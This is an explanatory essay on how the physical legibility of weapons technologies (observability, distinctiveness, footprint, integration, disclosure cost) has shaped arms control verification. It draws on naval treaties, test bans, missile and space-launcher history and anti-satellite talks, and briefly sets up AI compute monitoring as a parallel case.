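# How the physical legibility of a technology shapes whether it can be controlled by agreement

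## What legibility means and why agreements need it

In arms control, states that may one day fight each other agree to limit their weapons, or what they do with them. Whether a limit can work depends partly on how easily outsiders can see the technology and how closely it physically resembles things the agreement allows. A missile silo is visible to satellites and looks unlike most civilian structures, while a fermenter sits indoors and can look the same whether it is used to make vaccines or biological weapons.

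In 2021 researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California used commercial satellite images to find 119 nearly identical construction sites in a grid across the desert near Yumen, in north-west China. The sites had features that matched China's existing launch facilities for nuclear missiles, according to Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). Analysts were soon studying three such fields. Outsiders could follow the work even though, as Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* recounts, the programme was top secret, the builders had put shelters over the holes, and the Chinese government would neither confirm nor deny what lay underneath.

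A fermenter is a vessel for growing microbes under controlled conditions. Brewers use fermenters, and so do the makers of insulin, biological pesticides and anthrax vaccine. The same vessel could grow anthrax for a weapon. Shea (2004), in *Dual-Use Biological Equipment*, a briefing for the US Congress, noted that home brewers can use a closed five-gallon plastic bucket as a fermenter. American export rules at the time covered fermenters above 100 litres, but by one estimate 10 or 50 litres would be enough for a small weapons effort. A satellite photograph would show the roof of the building but not the equipment inside. Even the purpose of a whole factory can be unclear. Iraq maintained that its plant at Al Hakam made protein for animal feed, then admitted that it was the country's main factory for biological agents. United Nations reports, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists,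 had already noted design features that a feed plant did not need, but seeing those features required access to the site.

*Legibility* is how easily outsiders can tell from physical evidence what a state has or is doing. The term comes from James C. Scott's work on how states see the societies they govern. In arms control, the observer is another state.

### Why a limit that both sides want still needs checking

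Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control its standard definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). It covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to cut the cost of preparing for it. A longer passage, which Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), explains the premise that even enemies have common interests, starting with avoiding a war that neither wants. Because the definition is based on purpose, it includes caps on numbers, demilitarised zones, bans on using a weapon, and terms that a victor imposes on the loser. On that broad reading, the political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713. That makes arms control only somewhat more frequent than war between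 states, even though it could save governments a lot of money and greatly reduce their risk.

Agreements need legibility partly because a shared interest in a limit does not remove the temptation to break it. Suppose two states each build a hundred missiles a year, and both would prefer that neither built any. Each would do better still by building in secret while the other held back, and would do worst if it held back while the other built. If neither can see what the other is doing, signing an agreement does not change these incentives, and a cautious government goes on building. Checking helps because a state that expects to be discovered has less to gain from cheating. Checking also gives the honest state a chance to catch up before the damage is done.

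How much checking a deal needs therefore depends on how strong the parties think the temptation to cheat is. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, under which the United States and Russia each promised to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told the Senate that neither side had any interest in evading the terms, because they only recorded what both planned to do anyway. Each government declared its own number, and Woolf (2011) observed in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that neither could confirm the other's. States with little to fear from each other's cheating can tolerate such an arrangement, but rivals in a close race would not accept it.

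*Verification* means gathering evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some evidence comes from *national technical means*, which are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors that it can use without entering the other side's territory. Some comes from *on-site inspection*, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. Woolf stressed that the judging is more political than technical, because the evidence nearly always leaves something unclear and somebody has to decide whether it matters.

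No treaty is "100% verifiable", in Woolf's phrase, so governments have had to decide how much verification is enough. In the 1970s the United States called a treaty adequately verifiable if it was highly confident that it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. Reagan's officials thought this too lax and wanted to detect smaller violations as well, because a rival that cheats freely does political harm even when the violations have no military effect. Woolf found that the two standards differed little when officials had to defend an actual treaty.

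The 1970s formula has two parts, an amount and a time. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to undermine the other side's security. Detection is timely if

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation yields a usable advantage.

Both parts vary greatly with the technology. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A few hidden extra warheads would change little against a force of that size, and a rival would need a long and conspicuous building programme to gain an edge. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's technical advisory body, judged that a small site could produce a militarily significant quantity of a biological agent within days. Inspections fast enough for missiles could therefore come weeks too late for biological weapons. Safeguards on civilian nuclear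 programmes have the same two-part aim, which the IAEA Bulletin, the journal of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material.

### Five properties that make up legibility

*Observability* is whether anyone can detect an object or activity, either from outside or with access. *Distinctiveness* is how easily an observer can tell the forbidden form from permitted ones. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe call this "distinguishability" in *Dual Use Deception*.

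Analysts can see an object in a satellite image without knowing its purpose. By 1962 American intelligence had located the major facilities of the Soviet space programme, but the programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military missiles, so a photograph of a rocket on its pad did not show what the rocket was for. Better cameras have not solved this problem. In 2026 Reuters reported on satellite images of more than 80 new launch pads near the silo field at Hami, in China. The pads might serve mobile missile launchers or air-defence batteries.

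Conversely, a weapon can be easy to distinguish from civilian technology but hard to find. A tank seen clearly is easy to tell from a tractor, but it can be hidden in a barn or moved overnight. Vaynman and Volpe found that several agreements on conventional weapons needed inspectors because the weapons, though they looked nothing like their civilian counterparts, were small or mobile enough to hide.

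*Physical footprint* means the sites, materials, equipment, energy and people that an activity needs, and how few suppliers provide them. It differs from observability because a thing may be hard to find even when everything needed to make it is easy to find. The standard example is a long-range missile carried on a truck. A satellite may lose track of it in a forest, but the missile must first be built at an assembly plant. START, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, allowed each side to keep permanent monitors at the plants that assembled such missiles. Brewing in a bucket has no comparable site where monitors could be posted.

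Footprint also affects what a treaty counts. A *proxy* is a legible thing that a treaty limits in place of the less legible thing its parties care about. Past nuclear treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and covered warheads only indirectly, through accounting rules. Legibility was not the only reason for this. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that negotiators mainly worried about a surprise first strike, and a warhead in storage cannot be used in one.

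*Integration* is how widely a state uses a technology across its armed forces and economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection of it reveals about other things. People often treat integration as part of being *dual-use*, which means having both civilian and military applications. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label does little to separate technologies that are easy to control by agreement from those that are hard. Warships are distinctive, with heavy guns and armour that no freighter carries, but they are also highly integrated, and an inspector in a shipyard would see a good deal of the rest of the navy. Uranium enrichment is not distinctive at all, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But it is separate from the rest of a country's forces, so an inspector there learns little about the army or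 the air force. Vaynman and Volpe think this isolation helps explain why so many states have let nuclear inspectors in.

*Disclosure cost* is the harm a state suffers from what monitoring reveals beyond compliance. Integration tends to raise this cost, but it can be high without any integration. A nuclear warhead has one narrow job, and examining it would reveal almost nothing about tanks or radar, but it would reveal the warhead's design, which nuclear powers guard closely. To limit this exposure, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked between 1996 and 2002 on equipment with an *information barrier*, which lets an inspector confirm key characteristics of the weapons-grade material without access to the sensitive measurements. Vaynman and Andrew Coe have built a bargaining model of this tension between assuring others of compliance and exposing secrets.

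### The AI terms

Governments and researchers now ask the same questions about advanced AI, which requires a few technical terms. *Training* is the computation that produces or changes an AI model. The system processes huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, the *model weights*, until its outputs improve. Anyone who wants to run the model needs the file of weights, which fits on a portable drive. *Inference* is the computation that runs the finished model to get outputs, such as answers or code. Both use *AI chips*, processors that carry out very many simple calculations at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in *data centres*, large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. *Compute* means the amount of calculation, or the hardware that supplies it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers monitoring training compute the most straightforward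 way to verify a limit on advanced AI, because data centres and their power sources are visible.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that legibility widens or narrows the range of workable agreements but does not by itself produce one. Vaynman and Volpe tested a version of this claim on 24 military technologies. They say that technology has no "determinative" effect and that they hold politics constant to isolate the effect technology does have.

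The test-ban talks of 1963 are an example of this narrowing. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were, as Daley puts it, political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed did not ban underground tests, only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could for the most part detect from home with its own sensors.

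Legibility alone does not produce an agreement. China's missile silos are about as legible as a weapons programme can be, yet no treaty limits them. By April 2026 the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia had expired without a replacement, though silos and bombers were no harder to photograph than before. Daley points out that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint where none exists.

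Legibility probably explains the form an agreement can take better than its timing, which may have little to do with physics. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that states tend to reach agreements when upheaval in a rival's domestic politics makes its intentions uncertain, because a rival that looked sure to cheat now might not, and close monitoring makes the risk worth taking. Her leading example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The missiles had not become much easier to see that year, but American officials were negotiating while they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

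The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case because it covers something nobody can check. It bans an entire class of weapons and has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because the missing verification left it badly flawed. That reading is fair but slightly generous, since states did sign. It also means that counting signatures cannot test the theory, which is about agreements that work.

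## What can be observed without the other side's permission

States have sometimes kept agreements without inspectors, relying on what each side could see or hear from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked this way, as did the nuclear test ban of 1963 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. The parties mostly limited only what they could observe this way.

### What observability depends on

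Whether an outsider notices an object depends on its size, its signature, how long it is exposed, and the sensor used. A *signature* is anything an instrument can detect from a distance, such as heat, sound, radiation or vibrations in the ground. Observability therefore changes when either the object or the sensor does. The cameras on the first successful American spy satellites, in 1960, could pick out objects about 12 metres across. By 1967, later cameras in the same series could pick out objects of about two metres, which made a Soviet missile silo much easier to see even if nobody had altered it.

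Exposure matters because repeated looks add up. If each look has an independent chance *p* of revealing something, the chance that it escapes *n* looks is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An observer with only a one-in-five chance each month of noticing a warship under construction has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.8³⁶) of missing it every month if it spends three years in the yard. A truck-mounted missile that is in the open for only two such looks has a 64 per cent chance of going unnoticed. These figures assume that missing the target once does not change the chance of missing it the next time. A permanent roof over the shipyard would block every look, which is why some later treaties restricted concealment.

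### Why warships could be counted

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington naval treaty in February 1922 to prevent a building race that none of them wanted to pay for. It mainly limited *capital ships*, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the largest guns. The treaty text (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of replacement capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start building one for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended the building pause and added limits on American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

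Neither treaty provided for inspection. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's historical study of the period, found no sign that the negotiators had even considered a control agency. The powers apparently meant to rely on their naval attachés, officers posted to embassies, who rarely complained that they lacked information.

Battleships were easy to observe without a rival's permission because they were huge, were usually built in open yards, and took years to finish. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote the British Admiralty's advice to the cabinet in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to establish how many ships a rival had or how large their guns were. American officials thought capital ships "easy to count and difficult to hide".

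The slow building mattered as much as the size. In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and the other can watch only from outside. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, an agreement can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that outside monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater can lose once the other side finds out. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under the punishment for cheating, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose, for illustration, that *S* = 4, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.1. If the effort has a 5 per cent chance of success per period, monitoring needs only about a 5 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. If the chance of success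 is 20 per cent, monitoring needs about a 34 per cent chance. A battleship took years to finish, so the chance of completing one secretly within a single period was low, and fairly poor espionage would be enough.

### Cheating on tonnage

Outsiders could count ships more easily than they could weigh them. A ship's displacement is the weight of water its hull pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. The treaty used *standard displacement*, meaning the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, weapons and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, traces this rule to American objections. American warships had to cross the Pacific, so counting fuel would have left them with less weight for guns and armour than an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean. But no ship in service was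 ever in that condition, so nobody could determine a ship's treaty displacement just by looking at it in harbour.

Each power had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement capital ship or carrier, and report the ship's standard displacement, its length and beam (width) at the waterline, and its draft (the depth of hull under water). The other powers could check the length and beam from a good photograph. Draft was harder to check because it changed with the load. On a hull 200 metres long and 20 metres wide, roughly the size of a large cruiser, one extra metre of draft means the ship weighs about 2,800 tons more.

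Japan cheated on the displacement of its new cruisers, understating it by as much as 3,000 tons, according to Hoffman (1991) in *Naval Arms Control Wins*. The four ships of the Mogami class, which Japan declared at 8,500 tons, displaced about 11,000. The United States also understated the displacement of the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga. It listed them at 33,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed for ships converted from unfinished battlecruisers, though each displaced about 36,000. According to Naval Gazing, the United States justified the difference with a clause that let existing ships gain 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines.

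German ships, which the Washington treaty did not cover, give some idea of how much excess a navy could hide. Germany agreed in 1937 to send Britain the details of its building programme in advance, then falsified the displacement of its capital ships by 20 per cent, according to the Nuremberg record reproduced by PHDN, a French history website. It also turned two ships planned at 10,000 tons into ships of 26,000. Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, agreed at Nuremberg that any foreign naval expert would notice that change on sight, according to the transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website. Naval Gazing puts the excess a navy could hide at about 30 per cent. This is a hobbyist's guess, but the Mogami class was almost exactly that much over. In 1932 the Admiralty had similarly accepted that espionage would miss small excesses but expected it to catch large ones.

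The hidden tonnage seems to have made little difference. It gave Japan heavier cruisers, but no more of them than the treaty allowed. Hoffman found no indication that the extra size decided any battle, and he credits Japan's early night victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties. That is about right for the number of capital ships, but too generous given the cruisers.

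Accounts of cheating often cite the Japanese battleship Yamato, which was roughly twice the permitted size. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (Hall 1982) dates its keel to about the end of 1934, which would have made it a gross violation. The usual date is November 1937, and Hoffman also gives that year, after the treaties had lapsed. Japan had announced in 1934 that it would leave them, giving the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Rumours of a giant Japanese battleship were circulating in Europe and the United States by May 1936, well before Japan laid the keel, and the Japanese government promptly denied them.

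The naval treaties may have held partly because some parties did not want to break them. Hall shows that Britain and the United States stayed well below their limits in several classes of ship, because neither expected war soon and both wanted to save money. We therefore cannot learn from their compliance whether spies can deter cheating. Japan is a better test because it wanted more ships. It kept its fleet at the treaty limits on numbers, where others would have caught a violation, but broke the limits on tonnage, where they probably would not have.

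The treaties also had gaps unrelated to observability. The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, although attachés could count them almost as easily as battleships. Britain believed it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the Americans or the Japanese would accept. The conference therefore dropped the limit, and a race to build cruisers followed.

With no observers in the western Pacific, American officials could not see whether Japan was complying with the Washington treaty. The treaty barred Japan from fortifying certain Pacific islands, including, on the American reading, those it held under a League of Nations mandate. No foreign naval officer could visit the mandated islands, and by the late 1920s many Americans were convinced that Japan was secretly fortifying them. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study reports that Japanese records did not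 support this. Even so, Japan got no credit for any compliance, because nobody could see it, and the suspicion helped persuade American officials that Japan would not keep its word. Officers who had scorned inspection came to want it.

### Nuclear tests and the limits of seismology

A nuclear explosion is hard to hide in most places. In the atmosphere, it produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris. Wind carries the debris across borders, where aircraft and ground stations can collect it. Underwater, the sound can travel thousands of kilometres. In space, there is no air to absorb the X-rays and gamma rays, so a satellite with the right detectors can detect them from far away. The United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in October 1963, the month the test ban took effect.

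In an underground nuclear test, rock blocks the flash and usually holds most of the debris, leaving mainly seismic waves to detect. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slip past each other. As a result, an explosion usually makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose first waves to arrive are equally strong. Seismologists need a clear record of both kinds of wave to make this comparison, and the surface waves from a small event can disappear into the earth's background vibration. A one-kiloton test in hard rock shakes the ground about as much as a magnitude 4 earthquake, and more than ten thousand earthquakes of roughly that size occur every year. A state can weaken the signal further by setting off the device in a large underground cavity.

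This uncertainty lay behind the dispute over whether inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors three or seven times a year. Washington had come down from twenty in earlier rounds, and Khrushchev had gone up to three after a period of refusing any. Daley notes that the sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Each visit would also have given the inspecting side a chance to spy.

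Suppose that seismologists could not explain 100 Soviet tremors in a year, and that ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of reaching the site of at least one test, and seven visits a 53 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better than chance by picking the most suspicious tremors, though the Soviet Union could also have kept its tests small or muffled them. A government could have accepted a 27 per cent chance if it thought exposure would be ruinous for Moscow, but would have found even 53 per cent too low if it feared missing even a few tests.

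In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They and other countries kept testing underground, where about three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests to date have taken place. The treaty stopped its parties from spreading fallout through atmospheric tests but did much less to stop them from developing new warheads.

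The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids nuclear explosions everywhere. Its planned monitoring network has 337 facilities, including seismic stations, underwater microphones, detectors for very low-pitched sound in the air, and stations and laboratories that detect radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield below one kiloton and took place before many of the stations were in place.

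Those tests also show why the network needs several kinds of sensor. Seismic stations can establish that an underground event was an explosion, but scientists usually need radioactive gas leaked from the site to prove that it was nuclear. A station in Canada detected such gas within about two weeks of the 2006 test. The network took 55 days to detect any after the 2013 test, and it found none after the 2009 test. North Korea announced its tests, so they cannot show how the network would perform against a state that tried to hide a very small one.

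The treaty has not entered into force because it needs ratification by all 44 states on a list of those with nuclear technology, and several, including the United States and China, have signed but never ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The stations already operate, but members cannot use the treaty to demand an on-site inspection after a suspicious event until it enters into force.

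### Permission to watch from outside

The attachés, spies and travellers who watched the shipyards were part of what American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Conclusion* calls "national means". Satellites and seismic stations later added "technical" means. Before the 1970s, states had no agreed right to photograph each other from above. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory in 1960 and at first also objected to reconnaissance satellites.

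In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, and the talks failed. In 1972 it and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar freeze on missile launchers, without inspections, as part of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to satellites, which by 1972 could monitor fixed silos well enough for a deal without inspectors. Satellites probably explain much of the difference, but the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by 1972, whereas in 1964 it was far behind and a freeze would have kept it there.

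A treaty could rely on satellites to monitor missile silos because silos cannot move, so a satellite that misses one on one day can photograph it the next. This did not work for intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so the 1987 treaty added inspectors.

SALT I allowed each side to check compliance using its national technical means, such as satellites, as long as it respected international law. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means, which ruled out attacking or blinding a satellite that was monitoring the treaty. Each also promised not to impede this monitoring through deliberate concealment. The treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, signed on the same day, had matching clauses. Neither treaty required either side to show anything new, and both explicitly allowed existing construction practices to continue.

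The concealment rule soon caused a dispute. In the 1970s the US Air Force put prefabricated shelters over some of its Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather during work on them. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its view, and the United States eventually cut their size by about half. China also put shelters like these over its silos near Yumen, but no treaty forbade them.

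*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses that forbade interference with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other sensors, came from treaties between two states, and so did all seven bans on concealment. Part of the reason is that few states besides the superpowers had satellites worth protecting during the Cold War, and a state without satellites gains little from a promise that nobody will interfere with them. The dataset's count leaves out some exceptions, such as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed and which forbade both interference and concealment.

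In the dataset, 47.4 per cent of the inspection arrangements in multilateral treaties used an international body's inspectors, compared with 4.9 per cent in bilateral treaties. Those bodies also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a future multilateral AI treaty should also forbid interference with national technical means, since individual states would probably do some of the monitoring of power use and chips themselves.

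## Telling the forbidden from the permitted

An observer who has found an object still has to decide whether a treaty allows it. How much a photograph helps depends on how different the forbidden and permitted objects look:

odds after looking = odds before looking × (chance of this picture if the object is forbidden ÷ chance of this picture if it is permitted).

A sharper camera helps an analyst tell two technologies apart only if they differ in some visible way. If missiles and space launchers stand on the same sort of pad, an analyst who thinks a new rocket is equally likely to be either would learn nothing from a picture of its pad. But if missiles are fifty times as likely as space launchers to sit in underground silos, a picture of the rocket in a silo would raise the odds that it is a missile from even to 50 to 1.

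### Four sources of distinctiveness

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinctiveness by four attributes. One is *physical characteristics*, meaning the size, shape, materials and signatures of the technology itself. Warships are physically distinctive, but a microbe grown for a weapon may be the same organism that a vaccine maker grows.

The *development pathway* is the route from research to finished product. If the civilian and military versions need the same equipment and manufacturing methods, a state can get most of the way to a weapon while doing only what a civilian programme would do.

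The *deployment pattern* is where a state puts a technology and how the state uses it. An analyst interprets two identical rockets differently if one stands at a civilian space centre and the other at a guarded missile base.

*Conversion speed* is how fast a state could turn the civilian version into a military one. It affects whether other states can detect the conversion in time. Satellites have many chances to photograph a conversion that takes two years, but may have none if it takes a weekend.

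Nuclear technology does badly on all four. The same plants can supply both power stations and bombs, and civilian and military work overlap until a state starts building the weapon itself. A state can also disguise a weapons programme as a civilian one, and it can convert a civilian programme faster as it accumulates enriched uranium or plutonium. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

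A technology's attributes can also support different scores. Vaynman and Volpe then decide which attribute matters most and give the technology a single score, high or low. That takes judgement, and a researcher who already knows which negotiations failed could lean towards the score that fits the outcome. Vaynman and Volpe publish their scoring rules and case studies so others can check them. Rockets and spacecraft are probably the most useful cases, because their scores changed over time while the main rivals stayed the same.

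### How missiles and space launchers grew apart

Early long-range rockets served as both missiles and space launchers. Soviet engineers designed the R-7, which launched Sputnik in 1957, as a missile, and the first American astronauts to reach orbit rode modified Atlas missiles.

When the United States proposed its missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet missile and space programmes still shared boosters and launch sites. Under a freeze that exempted space launches, the Soviet Union could have kept building missiles and called them space launchers. American negotiators therefore asked to inspect both missile sites and civilian launch sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

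Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket became less alike, for reasons that had little to do with arms control. Missiles had to survive an attack and fire at short notice, so both countries moved them into hardened silos. Space launchers had to lift heavier spacecraft. They became larger, continued to use liquid fuel, and flew from well-known sites surrounded by a lot of equipment. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell Soviet missiles from Soviet space launchers, and in the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections.

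The two countries used this difference in SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty, which they signed in 1979. The treaty leaves space launchers out of the count and forbids either side from converting them into launchers for long-range missiles (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

The rival explanation is that better satellites made a deal possible. Coe and Vaynman made that case in an earlier study. Vaynman and Volpe reply by citing the 1971 intelligence estimate. It attributed the distinction to the larger boosters and separate launch facilities that the Soviet Union needed for more complicated space missions, rather than to better pictures.

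This evidence shows that the rockets had changed, but a freeze without inspectors also needed better cameras. Even the best camera of 1967 could not have distinguished a missile from a space launcher in 1962, and the cameras of 1960 would probably have missed many of the silos that later made missiles distinctive.

### How spacecraft became harder to tell apart

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, but gives them no right to inspect one another's satellites. American officials were content to rely on their own intelligence. Satellites were few and simple, with narrow purposes, and Vaynman and Volpe found little worry in the declassified reports they examined about mistaking a scientific satellite for an armed one. A 1966 report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it "extremely difficult to conceal" a programme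 to put bombs in orbit, though a whole programme is easier to notice than a bomb inside one satellite.

The treaty covers neither weapons with conventional explosives nor nuclear-armed interceptors that climb straight to their target without entering orbit, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, a history that the Office of Technology Assessment prepared for Congress in 1985. The United States had such interceptors on Johnston Island in the Pacific when it signed the treaty.

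During the 1970s crews docked with space stations, and American engineers were developing the Space Shuttle, a reusable craft designed to carry satellites into orbit and bring them back. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The physical differences between peaceful and military craft therefore shrank, and so did the time a state would need to convert one into the other. Armies had also begun to use satellites for targeting and navigation, so *anti-satellite weapons*, which destroy or disable satellites, became more useful.

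The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon between 1968 and 1971 and resumed testing in 1976. President Jimmy Carter proposed limits on such weapons the following year. American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, then in Bern and Vienna in 1979.

The Soviet side repeatedly asked to count the Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, even before it first flew in 1981. Gleason (2024), a space policy researcher at the Aerospace Corporation, lists the features that worried Moscow: a robotic arm, the ability to manoeuvre, and a cargo bay that could carry a captured satellite back to Earth. The Americans replied that they would not use the Shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to give the Soviet Union a way to check this. They wanted to limit only *dedicated* weapons, meaning craft built for attack and recognisable as such, which would have left out everything with a second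 use, including the Shuttle.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that this problem had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended them in December 1979. The diplomatic record supports this only in part. In May 1979 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet ambassador that the delegations had begun work on a joint draft. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, Vance thought the hardest remaining issue might be "hostile acts". The Soviet Union wanted a clause that would let either side destroy a satellite if it claimed to be the target of such an act. Better ways of identifying weapons would not have settled this dispute, because it was about when a state may attack.

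Vance may have exaggerated the progress to encourage Moscow. Still, verification does not seem to have been Washington's main concern either. A CIA memo complained that a policy meeting on 1 June 1978, a week before the talks opened, had not really discussed monitoring. The Soviet weapon was also already in service, while the Americans had yet to test theirs, so a permanent ban on testing might have left the United States behind.

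Vaynman and Volpe count 1981–82 as a second failed attempt, although the two sides hardly negotiated. In August 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty at the United Nations against stationing weapons in orbit, including on reusable piloted craft, a description that fitted the Shuttle. In a White House staff memo, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance had probably prompted the proposal. A broader Soviet draft in 1983 would have abolished all anti-satellite systems, without defining them, and banned military uses of crewed spacecraft. *ASAT Arms Control* notes that the ban on military uses conflicted with existing agreements, because the Shuttle launched satellites that the United States used to verify compliance. The United States refused to negotiate on either draft.

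Congress then made President Ronald Reagan explain his policy. His March 1984 report stated that some systems built for other missions were inherently capable of attacking satellites, which made a comprehensive ban impossible to verify. Inspections might help, but the information they revealed could create "an unacceptable risk" for the United States. Vaynman and Volpe treat the report as strong evidence for their theory because it describes both the difficulty of telling spacecraft apart and the security risk of inspections.

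Reagan's covering letter, published by the Reagan Library (1984), gave another reason, unrelated to verification. The administration saw Soviet satellites as a threat to deterrence because they could find targets for Soviet forces. A country that wants to be able to shoot down its rival's satellites has a reason to refuse a ban, even one it could verify perfectly.

In 1983 Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative and included weapons in space. Gleason argues that the administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons mainly to protect this plan, and that officials cited verification because they did not want to publicise that motive. Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, likewise concludes that Reagan would accept no limits on military activity in space because of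 their implications for missile defence.

This is evidence against the official explanation, but only partly against the idea that distinctiveness matters. An interceptor that can hit a missile in space can often hit a satellite too. In 1983 the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory called many of the advanced technologies for the two jobs "virtually indistinguishable". If the two kinds of weapon had looked and worked differently, the United States could have banned anti-satellite weapons and kept its missile defences. The resemblance mattered because Washington wanted one of the two. Both were military, so the problem was not one of telling civilian uses from military ones.

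The two governments began new talks on nuclear and space weapons in 1985, and Vaynman and Volpe date the last failed attempt at anti-satellite limits to 1987–89. American officials insisted that a ban would need on-site inspections, but they would not accept the security risks of letting inspectors look at American spacecraft. Bateman describes narrower options, including a ban on weapons that could reach satellites in high orbits. Neither side had such weapons, so there were none to find and destroy. Reagan turned down even these limits, which makes the 1980s a poor test of how much the physical problem alone would have prevented.

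### Close approaches and a suspected nuclear weapon

Companies and governments now carry out the manoeuvres that worried negotiators in the 1970s. In 2020 an American servicing craft docked with an ageing communications satellite and took over its steering, which extended the satellite's working life. In 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way of working ones, and a craft that can do this might also be able to tow a working satellite.

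Other satellites approach without docking. In early 2020 American commanders complained that two Russian satellites were following an American reconnaissance satellite. Russia described them as inspection satellites. The United States also has satellites that approach others in high orbit to inspect them. Observers on the ground can often measure such an approach, but an inspection and the start of an attack may follow the same path.

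Since 2008 China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. Gleason reports that the United States rejects it partly because nobody can define a space weapon when so many spacecraft have two uses. Gleason is more hopeful than most American officials, and SpaceNews quotes his judgement that improved American sensors have "apparently reduced the problem of distinction". The sensors should help where a weapon looks or moves differently from a servicing craft, but they will help less where the only difference is what the operator intends to do next. Townsend recounts in *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban* that American policy has meanwhile turned to limiting conduct, and that in 2022 the United States pledged not to test destructive anti-satellite weapons.

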